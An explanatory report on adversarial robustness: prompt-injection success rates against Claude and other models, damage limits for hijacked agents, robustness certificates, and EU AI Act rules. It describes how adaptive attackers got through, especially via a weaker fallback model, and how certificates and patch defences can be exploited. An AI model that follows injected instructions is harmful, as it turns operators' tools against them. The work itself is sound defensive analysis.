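At a success rate of 0.5%, an attacker who makes 139 independent attempts has an even chance of succeeding at least once. That rate is an average over beginners and experts, and over first guesses and attacks refined for days, so an operator who expects a skilled attacker should plan for a higher rate. Some attacks, however, work only on the model they were designed for. The organisers published 95 attacks that succeeded on Qwen, a model with downloadable weights, and none worked on any of the closed models.

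### Success rates by number of tries

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed attack success rates, broken down by type of task, number of attempts and safeguards in use. The next table comes from Gray Swan's benchmark, which uses 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models in its competitions. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 1, 10 or 15 attempts.

| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 15 tries |
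|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5's measured rate after 15 attempts was 6.5%, somewhat lower than the 8.6% or so expected if attempts were independent. Some scenarios are harder to attack than others, so an attempt that follows a failure is slightly less likely to succeed.

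Fable 5.1 did much worse against an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test. The attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario. Some tests included a filter that inspects a tool's output before the model acts on it.

| Model | Successful attempts, no filter | Successful attempts, with filter | Scenarios with at least one success, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
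| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

In the coding part of the fixed benchmark, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in only 0.3% of cases after 15 tries. The filter stopped more than three quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded against that model, but an attacker with 200 tries still got through in nine out of ten scenarios.

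When a request to Fable 5.1 looks like misuse for hacking, a classifier passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests in this test, and every successful attack was against it, which implies that the attacker succeeded on nearly 90% of the requests it handled. On the fixed benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.8 had succeeded only once in 1,653 runs (0.06%). The two tests used different scenarios, but such a large difference for the same model is strong evidence that testing with fixed attacks can't replace testing with adaptive ones.

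None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The formula for zero successes would put its true attack success rate below about 0.11%. However, the requests came from only 40 scenarios, and the classifier decided which ones Fable 5.1 received, so they may have been easier to resist. A buyer needs to test the whole service, including any model that takes over without the user choosing it.

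Anthropic considers this a stress test and argues that a real attacker wouldn't know the target's set-up and would risk detection with every attempt. Both points are reasonable, but these obstacles protect some sites more than others. Anyone can subscribe to a widely sold assistant and practise on it, whereas a utility's own instructions and tools are harder to copy unless the attacker has help from an employee or contractor.

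The success of attacks also depends on the type of task. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test. When the model controlled a computer screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a similar test of screen control seven months later, only two of 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. Developers have clearly made progress, but a good result on one type of task is little evidence of robustness on another.

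Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 as a browser assistant in 110 scenarios, with ten attack attempts in each. Without safeguards, 2.64% of attempts succeeded. None succeeded when Anthropic added its filter for incoming text and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. If the scenarios are independent, this result is compatible with attacks succeeding in up to 2.7% of new scenarios. It is also weaker evidence that the safeguards work because the testers had developed the attacks on an older model and hadn't adapted them to the safeguards.

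The newer Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). But it refused malicious requests from its own users less often than the other models tested, so an operator worried about insiders would need a separate test. Anthropic's cheaper Haiku 5.5 also became much better at ignoring hidden instructions, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). In November, Anthropic announced the successor to Fable 5.1 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

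Attackers have kept up so far. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks, includes successful attacks on leading models from every provider, among them Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor, a security company, has a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses, but one working attack is enough to show that a model isn't immune. The Decoder notes that OpenAI has also said prompt injection may never be fully solved.

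### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

An operator can reduce the damage from an attack without knowing how often attacks succeed. If attackers send n injected texts, each succeeds with probability p, and one success can do at most D worth of damage, then

expected damage ≤ n × p × D.

Better models and filters lower p. But if p falls from 1% to 0.1%, an attacker can compensate by sending ten times as many emails, at almost no cost. The attacker can't raise D, because it depends on what the operator allows the assistant to do. OpenAI's advice from March 2026 follows the same reasoning. According to the security company Penligent, it recommends designing systems to limit the impact even when an attacker manipulates the model.

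The table shows, for an example water utility whose assistant reads fault reports from the public, how the worst possible outcome becomes more severe as the utility gives the assistant more permissions.

| What the assistant may do | Worst result of a successful injection | What tighter limits cost the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise reports for staff | A false or incomplete summary | Staff write every work order |
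| Draft work orders for approval | Someone approves a plausible false order | Staff spend time checking each draft |
| Issue work orders itself | Crews go to the wrong place while real faults wait | Staff handle unusual cases by hand |
| Issue orders, read customer records and send email | Private data leaves the utility | Staff look up records and answer customers |

The largest jump is in the last row. Anthropic warns that any agent is exposed if it can both read private data and act on the user's behalf. The utility could split the work between two assistants, one that reads customer records but can't send anything, and one that sends messages but can't open the records. An instruction injected into a fault report would then have no direct way to get the data out, as long as the assistants can't pass free text to each other.

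A similar separation can keep untrusted text away from the model that acts. One model reads the fault report and has no tools. It may return only a type of fault and a district, each from a fixed list. A second model prepares the work order from those two values alone. An attacker can still cause a wrong choice from the lists, for example by making a burst main look like a billing question, but can't introduce an action that the utility didn't plan for.

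This protection makes the system less useful, because the fixed list also removes details that nobody anticipated. If a caller mentions that the water smells of petrol and the list has no such category, that detail never reaches the second model. The method suits sorting and routing better than technical help. An assistant that explains a pump manual has to pass on the manual's instructions, so a fixed list would remove most of its value.

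If the assistant drafts 200 work orders a day and a person takes a minute to check each one, approvals take three hours and 20 minutes of staff time a day. Staff who find nothing wrong for weeks may start to approve orders without reading them. The utility could require human approval only for actions that are expensive or hard to reverse and let the assistant do the rest alone.

Adding several obstacles also discourages some attackers. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day hacking contest with 217 active players. About 98% of them solved the introductory task, which had a simple safeguard, but only about 34% solved the final one, which had defences at several steps. A third is still a large share, and a site with one determined enemy can't rely on that person being among those who fail. The contest supports using several layers, but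 each layer should also limit the damage if an attacker gets past it.

Permissions can't prevent all harm, because an assistant that only writes summaries can still mislead the person who reads them. If an attacker makes it leave out a report about a failing valve, an operator may delay the repair. Keeping language models from directly controlling equipment, as official guidance advises, doesn't remove this risk. The utility can reduce it by linking every line of the summary to the original report, and by sending safety alarms to the control room through a channel the assistant can't change.

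## Mathematical guarantees of robustness

Attack tests can miss a model's weaknesses, but a robustness certificate rules them out within stated limits. For a model f, an input x and a set S of permitted changes, it proves that

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ in S.

A proof of robustness shows that a model's prediction for a given input stays the same under every change in a specified set. For an image, the set might contain every change that moves each pixel value by at most 2/255. The proof doesn't depend on the method of attack, so even a more skilled attacker can alter the prediction only by making a change outside the set. Each proof covers only one model and one input.

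Researchers summarise these proofs as certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which they can prove that no permitted change alters the answer. Certified accuracy is a lower limit on the true robust accuracy, and attack tests give an upper limit. Any gap between the two consists of images on which the attacks failed but for which researchers have no proof.

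### Bound propagation

Bound propagation starts with the range of values each input can take. It then calculates a range for each value the network computes, layer by layer. If the correct answer has the highest score throughout the final range, no permitted change to the input can change which answer the network gives.

Consider a network with one input x, which an attacker can set anywhere from −1 to 1, and two neurons, a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x). Suppose the score for the correct answer exceeds the score for the wrong one by

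m = 1.5 − a − b.

The output stays correct as long as m is positive. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a range for each neuron separately. Each neuron can reach 1, so the method must allow for both doing so at once, which would lower m to −0.5, and the proof fails. In fact, one of the two neurons is always zero, but separate ranges don't capture this.

Linear bounds preserve how a and b depend on x. For x between −1 and 1, a is at most (1 + x)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x, so a + b is at most 1. Therefore, m is at least 0.5, and the proof succeeds.

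The leading verification program, α,β-CROWN, bounds each neuron's output between straight lines and adjusts the slopes of the lines (the α) to tighten the bounds. If the bounds are still too loose, it picks a neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one where the neuron's input is negative and its output is zero, and one where the input is positive and passes through unchanged. The bounds are tighter because the neuron is exactly linear within each case, and the β terms include each case's condition in the calculation. The program keeps splitting until it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time.

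Researchers call this complete verification because, with enough time, it would settle the question either way. The time needed can be enormous, since 20 undecided neurons can produce more than a million cases.

### What verification programs can now prove

Verification researchers compare their programs in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that eight teams took part in 2025, with 16 regular benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025). The 2026 competition had 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. α,β-CROWN won by solving 3,164 of them, or 94%, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026).

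Of the problems it solved, α,β-CROWN proved the property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in the other 1,182, so a solved problem doesn't necessarily mean that the network was robust. The table gives its results on seven benchmarks.

| Task | Size of the networks | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 inputs, 13,000 parameters | 139 | 47 | 0 |
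| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 400–800 inputs, 60,000–262,000 parameters | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Power flow in a grid | 22–402 inputs, 4,000–680,000 parameters | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Malware classification | About 4,000 inputs, 102,000–1.5 million parameters | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 2,700–12,000 inputs, 0.9–1.8 million parameters | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 inputs, 68,000–76,000 parameters | 123 | 0 | 77 |
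| ImageNet photographs (VGG-16) | 150,528 inputs, 138 million parameters | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network here, but it had only 18 problems, some of which let the attacker change just one pixel. The vision transformers are over a thousand times smaller, but their internal calculations are harder to bound, and the benchmark's designers had removed the easy cases. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This result warrants caution because the designers had also removed most cases with counterexamples, so the benchmark may not expose a program that wrongly reports a proof.

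The power-flow benchmark is the closest to infrastructure work. Its networks take the electrical loads on a grid and predict how to run the generators at the lowest cost. The verifier must prove that, for all loads within a range around a known workable case, the prediction doesn't break the grid's limits by more than a set tolerance. These limits cover the power balance at each point, the flow on each line, each generator's output and the voltage.

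The designers had chosen ranges in which a simple PGD attack found no violations, but α,β-CROWN found six. An operator who relied on that attack alone would have missed them. The designers acknowledge that the load changes don't exactly match physical laws, so the 62 proofs cover only the networks' arithmetic and don't show that a real grid would be safe.

Image classifiers are much harder to certify against small changes to every pixel. The next table shows results for networks trained specifically to make proofs easier. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and images of 64 × 64 pixels.

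| Images and largest change | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy | No answer within 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, wider network | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At 8/255, both accuracy figures are far below the 93.6% and 75.28% that the record model achieved in attack tests. Few operators would accept a model that is wrong on more than 40% of ordinary inputs to get a proof of robustness for about a third of them.

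At 2/255, the wider network has the lower certified accuracy, but it isn't necessarily less robust, because the verifier ran out of time on it more often. If every unanswered case turned out to be robust, its true robust accuracy would be 74.61%, against 72.62% for the narrower network. Across six such networks, 2,994 of 60,000 attempts reached the time limit, using about 35 days of computing time without producing an answer.

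Verifiers can also make mistakes. The judges penalised the verifier NeuralSAT 94 times for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN once. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, solved 3,108 problems without a penalty and came second. Rounding is another problem because many proofs assume exact arithmetic, while the network runs with limited precision. The organisers eventually want verifiers to output proofs that separate software can check. Until then, a buyer could ask for the same result from two independent verifiers.

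### Randomized smoothing

Bound propagation requires access to the network's parameters, and it takes more time and memory as the network grows. Randomized smoothing only requires running the model many times, so it works with almost any design. It replaces the original classifier with a smoothed one, which makes many copies of the image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every value, runs the model on each copy and returns the most common answer.

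A small change to the original image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can shift only a limited share of the votes. Let p_A be a lower limit on the probability that the model gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and p_B an upper limit on the probability of the runner-up. Cullen and colleagues give the distance within which the answer can't change as

r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

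Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The distance r is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values.

Suppose σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326, so

r = 0.25 × 4.652 ≈ 1.16.

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the attacker changes all of them equally, the certificate covers changes of up to 1.16/√150,528 each, or about 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing every value by a single step of 1/255, or about 0.004, exceeds that limit.

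An attacker might instead change a few pixels a lot. Changing all three colour values of one pixel by half their range gives a distance of √(3 × 0.5²), or 0.87. Changing two pixels this way gives 1.22, which exceeds the certified radius. A sticker that changes 32 × 32 pixels by the same amount would give a distance of about 28, some 24 times the certified radius.

Certifying a larger radius takes much more computation. The limits p_A and p_B are estimated from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only at a chosen level of confidence. If all of 1,000 copies give the same answer, the formula for zero successes limits the combined probability of all other answers to 0.30% at 95% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.37. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the radius is about 2.0. A hundred times as much computation extends the radius by less than half, although many processors can share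 the work.

A larger σ would also extend the radius, but the model would then have to recognise noisier images. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *MRCert* that smoothing seriously reduces ordinary accuracy on ImageNet.

### Certificates against patches

A sticker changes a few pixels by any amount, so a certificate against it needs a different set S, containing every possible patch up to a certain size, at any position. PatchCleanser, a defence from 2022, provides such a certificate by hiding parts of the image.

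PatchCleanser uses a set of masks, arranged so that at least one of them completely covers any patch of the assumed size. To certify a clean image, it applies every possible pair of masks and checks that the model always gives the correct answer. If an attacker then adds a patch of that size, at least one mask, M, hides it completely. The attacked image under M is identical to the clean image under M, so the model gives the correct answer whichever second mask PatchCleanser adds.

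If the first mask misses the patch, one of the possible second masks will still cover it, and the model will then give the correct answer. The second masks therefore can't all produce the same wrong answer. This means PatchCleanser can look for a first mask under which every second mask gives the same answer, and safely return that answer without knowing where the patch is.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists PatchCleanser's results on ImageNet with a vision transformer, which is 84.8% accurate without the defence.

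| Share of the image that the patch covers | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |

The guarantee lowers ordinary accuracy by about one percentage point, far less than certificates against small changes to every pixel do. A model can often still recognise a photograph with two areas hidden, so it needs much less adjustment.

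Lyu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 75.5% for their defence against a 2% patch, using only one round of masks, but its guarantee appears to have a gap. Each patch lies under exactly k masks, and when the masked copies get different answers, the defence returns the answer that appears exactly k times. An attacker might design a patch that leaves one extra copy correctly classified. The correct answer would then appear k + 1 times, and the defence would fall back on the majority answer, which could be wrong. PatchCleanser's 62.1% is therefore the safer figure to rely on.

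These results don't necessarily hold for other images. On German traffic signs, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image, the original PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of test images with one network and 4.8% with another, because the networks had not been trained on partly hidden signs and misclassified them. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that training on masked images raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0% but lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.6 and 2.4 points. The tests used 2,000 images and only digital patches. A buyer should therefore ask for certified accuracy on images from the intended site.

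Certification is also slow. With 36 masks, each image has 36 single-masked and 630 double-masked versions, which matches the total of 666 that the traffic-sign researchers report. Zhou and colleagues report that certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with PatchCleanser took 38 to 40 hours, or nearly three seconds per image. That is acceptable for an evaluation before purchase but far too slow for checking every frame of live video on similar equipment.

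The certificate also limits the patch's size in pixels, but a sticker's size in pixels depends on its distance from the camera. With the camera in the earlier poster example, which had a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 20 cm sticker is wider than 32 pixels when it is less than 6.25 metres away, so a certificate for patches of up to 32 pixels would no longer apply. An attacker could also use two separate stickers to defeat a certificate that assumes one.

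### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates do not yet amount to security. A certificate shows that a model's answer is stable near a given input, not that the answer is correct. They give the example of a classifier that returns the same class for everything. If such a model screened baggage and labeled every bag harmless, every bag would receive a certificate, including those containing guns.

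An attacked input can receive a certificate. If the attacker pushes an image far enough into the wrong class, all its close neighbours are also in that class, so the proof succeeds and guarantees a wrong answer. Researchers avoid this problem by using the true labels to count only correctly classified test images, but an officer at a checkpoint has no such label for the next bag.

Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers. Someone who can see the certified radius of each input knows which nearby changes will fail and can search elsewhere, so operators should keep certificates confidential. The researchers also worry that the word "guarantee" will persuade operators to drop other protections. They consider the absence of a certificate the only reliable information an operator can act on today.

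An operator who knows how much an attacker can change an input can use a certificate to prove that an attack within that limit did not change the model's answer. Suppose an attacker can move an input by a distance of at most 1, and the input that arrives has a certified radius of 1.2. The original input must lie within that radius, so the model would have given it the same answer. The certificate doesn't show whether an attack took place or whether the answer is correct, and an attacker who exceeds the limit can still succeed.

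This argument is harder to apply to patches. Zhou and colleagues show that the usual masking certificate always fails on an image whose patch has fooled the model. The certificate requires the model to give the same answer for every masked version of the image, but hiding the patch changes the answer. The operator would therefore lose the certificate during an attack, even if the defence had recovered the correct label.

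The MRCert method hides up to four areas of an image at once and applies different conditions to clean and patched images. In a trial with 500 ImageNet pictures, it returned a correct and certified answer for 35.1% of the images on which a 16-pixel patch had fooled the model, and for 24.8% with a 32-pixel patch. PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, certified none of them. The tradeoff is lower certified accuracy on clean images, at 39.5% for 32-pixel patches compared with 53.4% for PatchCURE. An operator could accept certified answers automatically and send the rest to a person, but most attacked images would still need manual review.

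The case for certificates is much stronger when a network has few inputs and each has a known range. The ACAS Xu networks advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, using five numbers about the positions and movements of two aircraft. Engineers can state what the advice must be across whole regions of situations, and a verifier can check each region. The original verification attempts took between seconds and days, and some never finished. α,β-CROWN settled all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes each, many in around two seconds. Another benchmark covers control tasks with two to six variables, with safety properties that must hold across the entire permitted range. α,β-CROWN proved six of its 12 properties and found counterexamples to the other six.

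A water plant could use the same approach for a small controller, for example by requiring that the network never start the inlet pump when the reported tank level is above 90%, whatever the other sensor readings are. If a proof covers the full range of every sensor, the operator doesn't need to know what the unaltered readings were, and simple software can reject readings outside the range. The requirement also specifies the correct action, so a network that was consistently wrong would fail verification.

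However, the proof covers only what the network does with the readings it receives. If an intruder sends a false reading of 50% while the tank is nearly full, the network can start the pump without violating the proven property. Certificates for small controllers therefore work best alongside authenticated sensors or an independent level switch.

Language models are far from having such guarantees. One competition benchmark covers small classifiers that could screen text for a larger system. It represents each sentence as 30 numbers and tests a box of values that contains many known rewordings. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved 418 of the 1,080 properties and found counterexamples to the other 662. Each proof covers only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not the language model that converts sentences into numbers. An attacker's new wording might also fall outside the box.

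### Estimating a failure probability

When a proof is infeasible, a tester can estimate how often random changes cause an error. RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) does this without access to the model's parameters. It makes many randomly altered copies of an input, each changed by at most ε, and runs the model on each. For every copy, it records the highest confidence the model gives to any wrong answer.

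RoMA then tests whether these confidence scores follow a normal distribution. If they don't, it tries to transform them so that they do. It uses the fitted curve to calculate the probability that a wrong answer will exceed a chosen confidence threshold. A companion method, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs from one category, such as images of pedestrians, and adds a margin for sampling error.

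Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose using RoMA and gRoMA in regulation. A public authority would set the acceptable failure probability and the range of changes the system must withstand. The developer or an independent body would then run the methods, and the system would pass if the upper bound on its failure rate did not exceed the authority's figure. This separates the political decision about acceptable risk from the technical task of measuring it. It also gives outsiders a result they can reproduce.

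On the ACAS Xu networks, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of exact calculations and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. RoMA's formal guarantee applies only when the scores are normally distributed, and they often failed the normality test when researchers simulated typing errors in text for language models. In two of these cases that the researchers could check completely, the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true values. Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of changes until the scores pass the normality test, or counting every possible case where that is feasible.

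Very low failure rates are a more serious obstacle. Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with an automatic braking system and a limit of one failure in a billion hours, taken from aviation. They didn't test a real system. Their error margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which, for a failure limit d and 99% confidence, requires at least

n = ln(100) / (2d²)

samples, even if none of them fails. For d = 10⁻⁹, that is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, or 73 million years of testing at 1,000 images a second. The simpler formula for zero failures needs about 4.6 billion independent samples, or 53 days. Even this would establish a rate per image, not per hour. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so the limit for each image would have to be far stricter.

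An estimated failure probability also differs from a worst-case guarantee because it measures how often random changes cause errors, not whether any permitted change can. In the earlier linear model example, random changes typically moved the total by about 0.02, while an attacker's changes of the same size moved it by 7. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer once the total has moved by 1. A random change would have to move the total by about 45 times the typical amount to cause an error, so RoMA would estimate a failure probability of practically zero, even though an attacker could cause an error with only a seventh of the permitted change.

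RoMA measures how often random changes to an input cause a model to make an error, without changing the model. Randomized smoothing also uses random samples, but it creates a new classifier that takes a vote among the model's predictions on them. A theorem limits how much even the worst small change to an input can affect this new classifier.

Levy and Perl state that RoMA doesn't measure vulnerability to deliberate attacks. It suits accidental hazards, such as glare, a scratched lens or an ageing sensor. They also argue for sampling because they consider formal proofs impractical for networks with more than a few thousand neurons. The 2026 competition shows that this is no longer true in general. An operator who expects an attacker should therefore first check whether a worst-case proof is possible for the specific network and range of inputs.

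## What laws and official guidance require before deployment

The EU's AI Act requires some AI systems to withstand adversarial inputs, but it sets no limit on how often an attack may succeed. Official guidance for industrial plants, the North American power grid and the US military doesn't set one either. The company that sells the system or the organisation that runs it therefore usually sets the acceptance criterion, the measurable condition the system must meet before it may go into service.

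### What Article 15 of the AI Act requires

Article 15 applies to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. It binds the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A utility that builds its own plant detector is therefore a provider.

The Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout the system's life. It uses "robustness" more narrowly than most researchers do. Its paragraph on robustness covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, and suggests backup or fail-safe plans as a remedy. The next paragraph, on cybersecurity, covers adversarial examples, poisoned training data and attacks on confidentiality. A vendor who says a product meets the Act's robustness requirement may therefore be referring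 only to accidents, so a buyer should ask about both paragraphs.

The provider must take measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that use adversarial examples, and these measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. The article doesn't specify an attack success rate, the size of the change to the input or a number of trials. Under the article, the Commission must encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which would help define "appropriate". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and offers its analysis to the people writing the standards and benchmarks.

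The Act helps buyers by requiring the provider to disclose test results in the instructions for use. Article 15 covers the system's accuracy, and Article 13 adds the level of robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system. A buyer should also ask for the threat model and the permitted change used to produce any such figure.

A provider that breaches Article 15 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to myctrl.tools' *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*. For a large company the maximum is the higher of the two, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. For small and mid-sized companies it is the lower, so a company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €3 million. Authorities can also order a system off the market. But to punish weak robustness, an authority has to show that the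 level was inappropriate for the risk. Without a benchmark, that is much harder than showing that a provider did no testing.

### Which infrastructure and security systems count as high-risk

Under the EU AI Act, an AI system can be high-risk because it belongs to a product that EU safety law already regulates, or because its use is listed in Annex III. For infrastructure, Annex III covers safety components used in managing and operating road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 55*, lawmakers included these components because their failure may endanger life and health on a large scale.

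The Commission has drafted guidelines on where the line falls. These are some of the examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*.

| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Cameras, radar and drone controls that protect a site's perimeter | Yes |
| AI pressure sensor in a water network | Yes |
| Grid anomaly detector that supports decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Grid anomaly detector whose findings a human operator checks | No |
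| System that warns a grid control centre of a coming outage | No |
| Cybersecurity monitor for a grid's communication networks | No |
| Patrol robot in a heating plant | No |
| Software that manages trouble tickets for digital infrastructure | No |

Some of these distinctions are hard to apply. The two grid anomaly detectors could be the same software, since a person normally checks the findings of a tool that supports a decision about shutdown. The Commission excludes the patrol robot because it can detect problems but can't intervene, yet a perimeter camera can't intervene either.

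The Commission reasons that the outage warning system is one precaution among several, and that a false warning would not itself cause an outage. That reasoning leaves a gap that matters more for adversarial robustness, because an attacker would be more interested in preventing a real warning than in causing a false one. Forged sensor readings could make the system miss a fault, leaving operators without a warning when they need it.

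Network intrusion detectors used solely for cybersecurity fall outside the infrastructure category, even though attackers try to evade them every day. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains that the Commission distinguishes a "safety component" from a "cybersecurity component" and doesn't count these systems as the former. They could still be high-risk if they form part of a regulated product. A monitor that can also shut down a pump when it detects an intruder does more than cybersecurity, so its provider would have difficulty relying on the exclusion.

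Most of the EU's AI Act, including Article 15, doesn't apply directly to airport baggage scanners, because the EU's civil aviation security law covers them. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes technical rules for security equipment under the aviation law. Any duty to test a scanner against adversarial inputs would therefore be in those rules. The same arrangement applies to cars under the EU's vehicle approval laws and, since July 2026, to machinery.

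Annex III also covers only some face recognition systems. It includes those that identify people at a distance without their active involvement, but not those whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. For example, a camera that searches a crowd for wanted people is high-risk, while a gate that compares a traveller with a passport photo generally isn't.

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces this exclusion, which applies only to the extent that a system serves those purposes. The same perimeter detector could therefore be exempt at an army base and high-risk at a civilian power station.

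### The new deadlines and products already on the market

Article 15 was due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. A month before that date, the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which postponed its application to 2 December 2027 for those systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers said that standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready, and that keeping the old date would have raised costs without justification.

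The exemption for older products matters more than the delay. A high-risk system already on the market before the deadline has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, so a vendor that lawfully sells one unit of a perimeter camera system in November 2027 can go on selling identical units for years without meeting Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but private operators' systems have no final deadline.

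This rule exempts the security systems whose designs attackers have had longest to study, though for many other products it would be a sensible way to avoid repeating paperwork. It could also discourage vendors from making large improvements, since a significant design change would trigger the full set of obligations. A private utility that buys such a system in 2028 should ask when the first unit went on sale and, if that was before December 2027, write its own robustness requirements into the contract.

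The July 2026 regulation also rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The provider determines the intended purpose, which could tempt a vendor to describe a safety product as an efficiency tool. The product would still qualify under the second part of the definition if its failure would be dangerous.

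Under another change, a high-risk AI system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements, counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The explanatory text limits this to requirements that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers. A buyer should therefore check whether the declaration deals with adversarial inputs, since ordinary security measures such as encryption and software updates don't stop someone from wearing a printed pattern to fool a camera system.

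### The draft European standard, prEN 18282

Standards are supposed to supply much of the detail that Article 15 leaves out. Providers can choose whether to follow a standard, but if the EU has cited it in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a product that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers. The relevant draft on the cybersecurity of AI systems is prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC circulated for comment in May 2026.

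The draft is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a security measure achieves its goal. It has the provider describe the system's circumstances, identify vulnerabilities and threats, choose measures, test them and document the results. The part on adversarial testing has four headings:

- general requirements
- identification of relevant adversarial attacks
- test design and execution
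- attacker knowledge assumptions

The last heading is promising because a transfer attack and a white-box attack can give very different results for the same model. The draft also has headings for red-team testing, in which people play the attacker, and for the events that trigger new tests.

In the draft's contents list, acceptance criteria have a separate heading, but it shares a page with two other kinds of testing and the start of the documentation chapter. The adversarial testing clauses also take up about a page in total. That leaves little room for separate pass marks for perimeter cameras, water sensors and language-model assistants, so providers probably have to set and justify their own.

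Under the draft's opening principles, a provider can replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. The draft also states that nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk and that it offers no guarantee against all possible attacks. This fairly describes the state of the art, but it means a vendor can meet the standard and still sell a system that a skilled attacker can fool.

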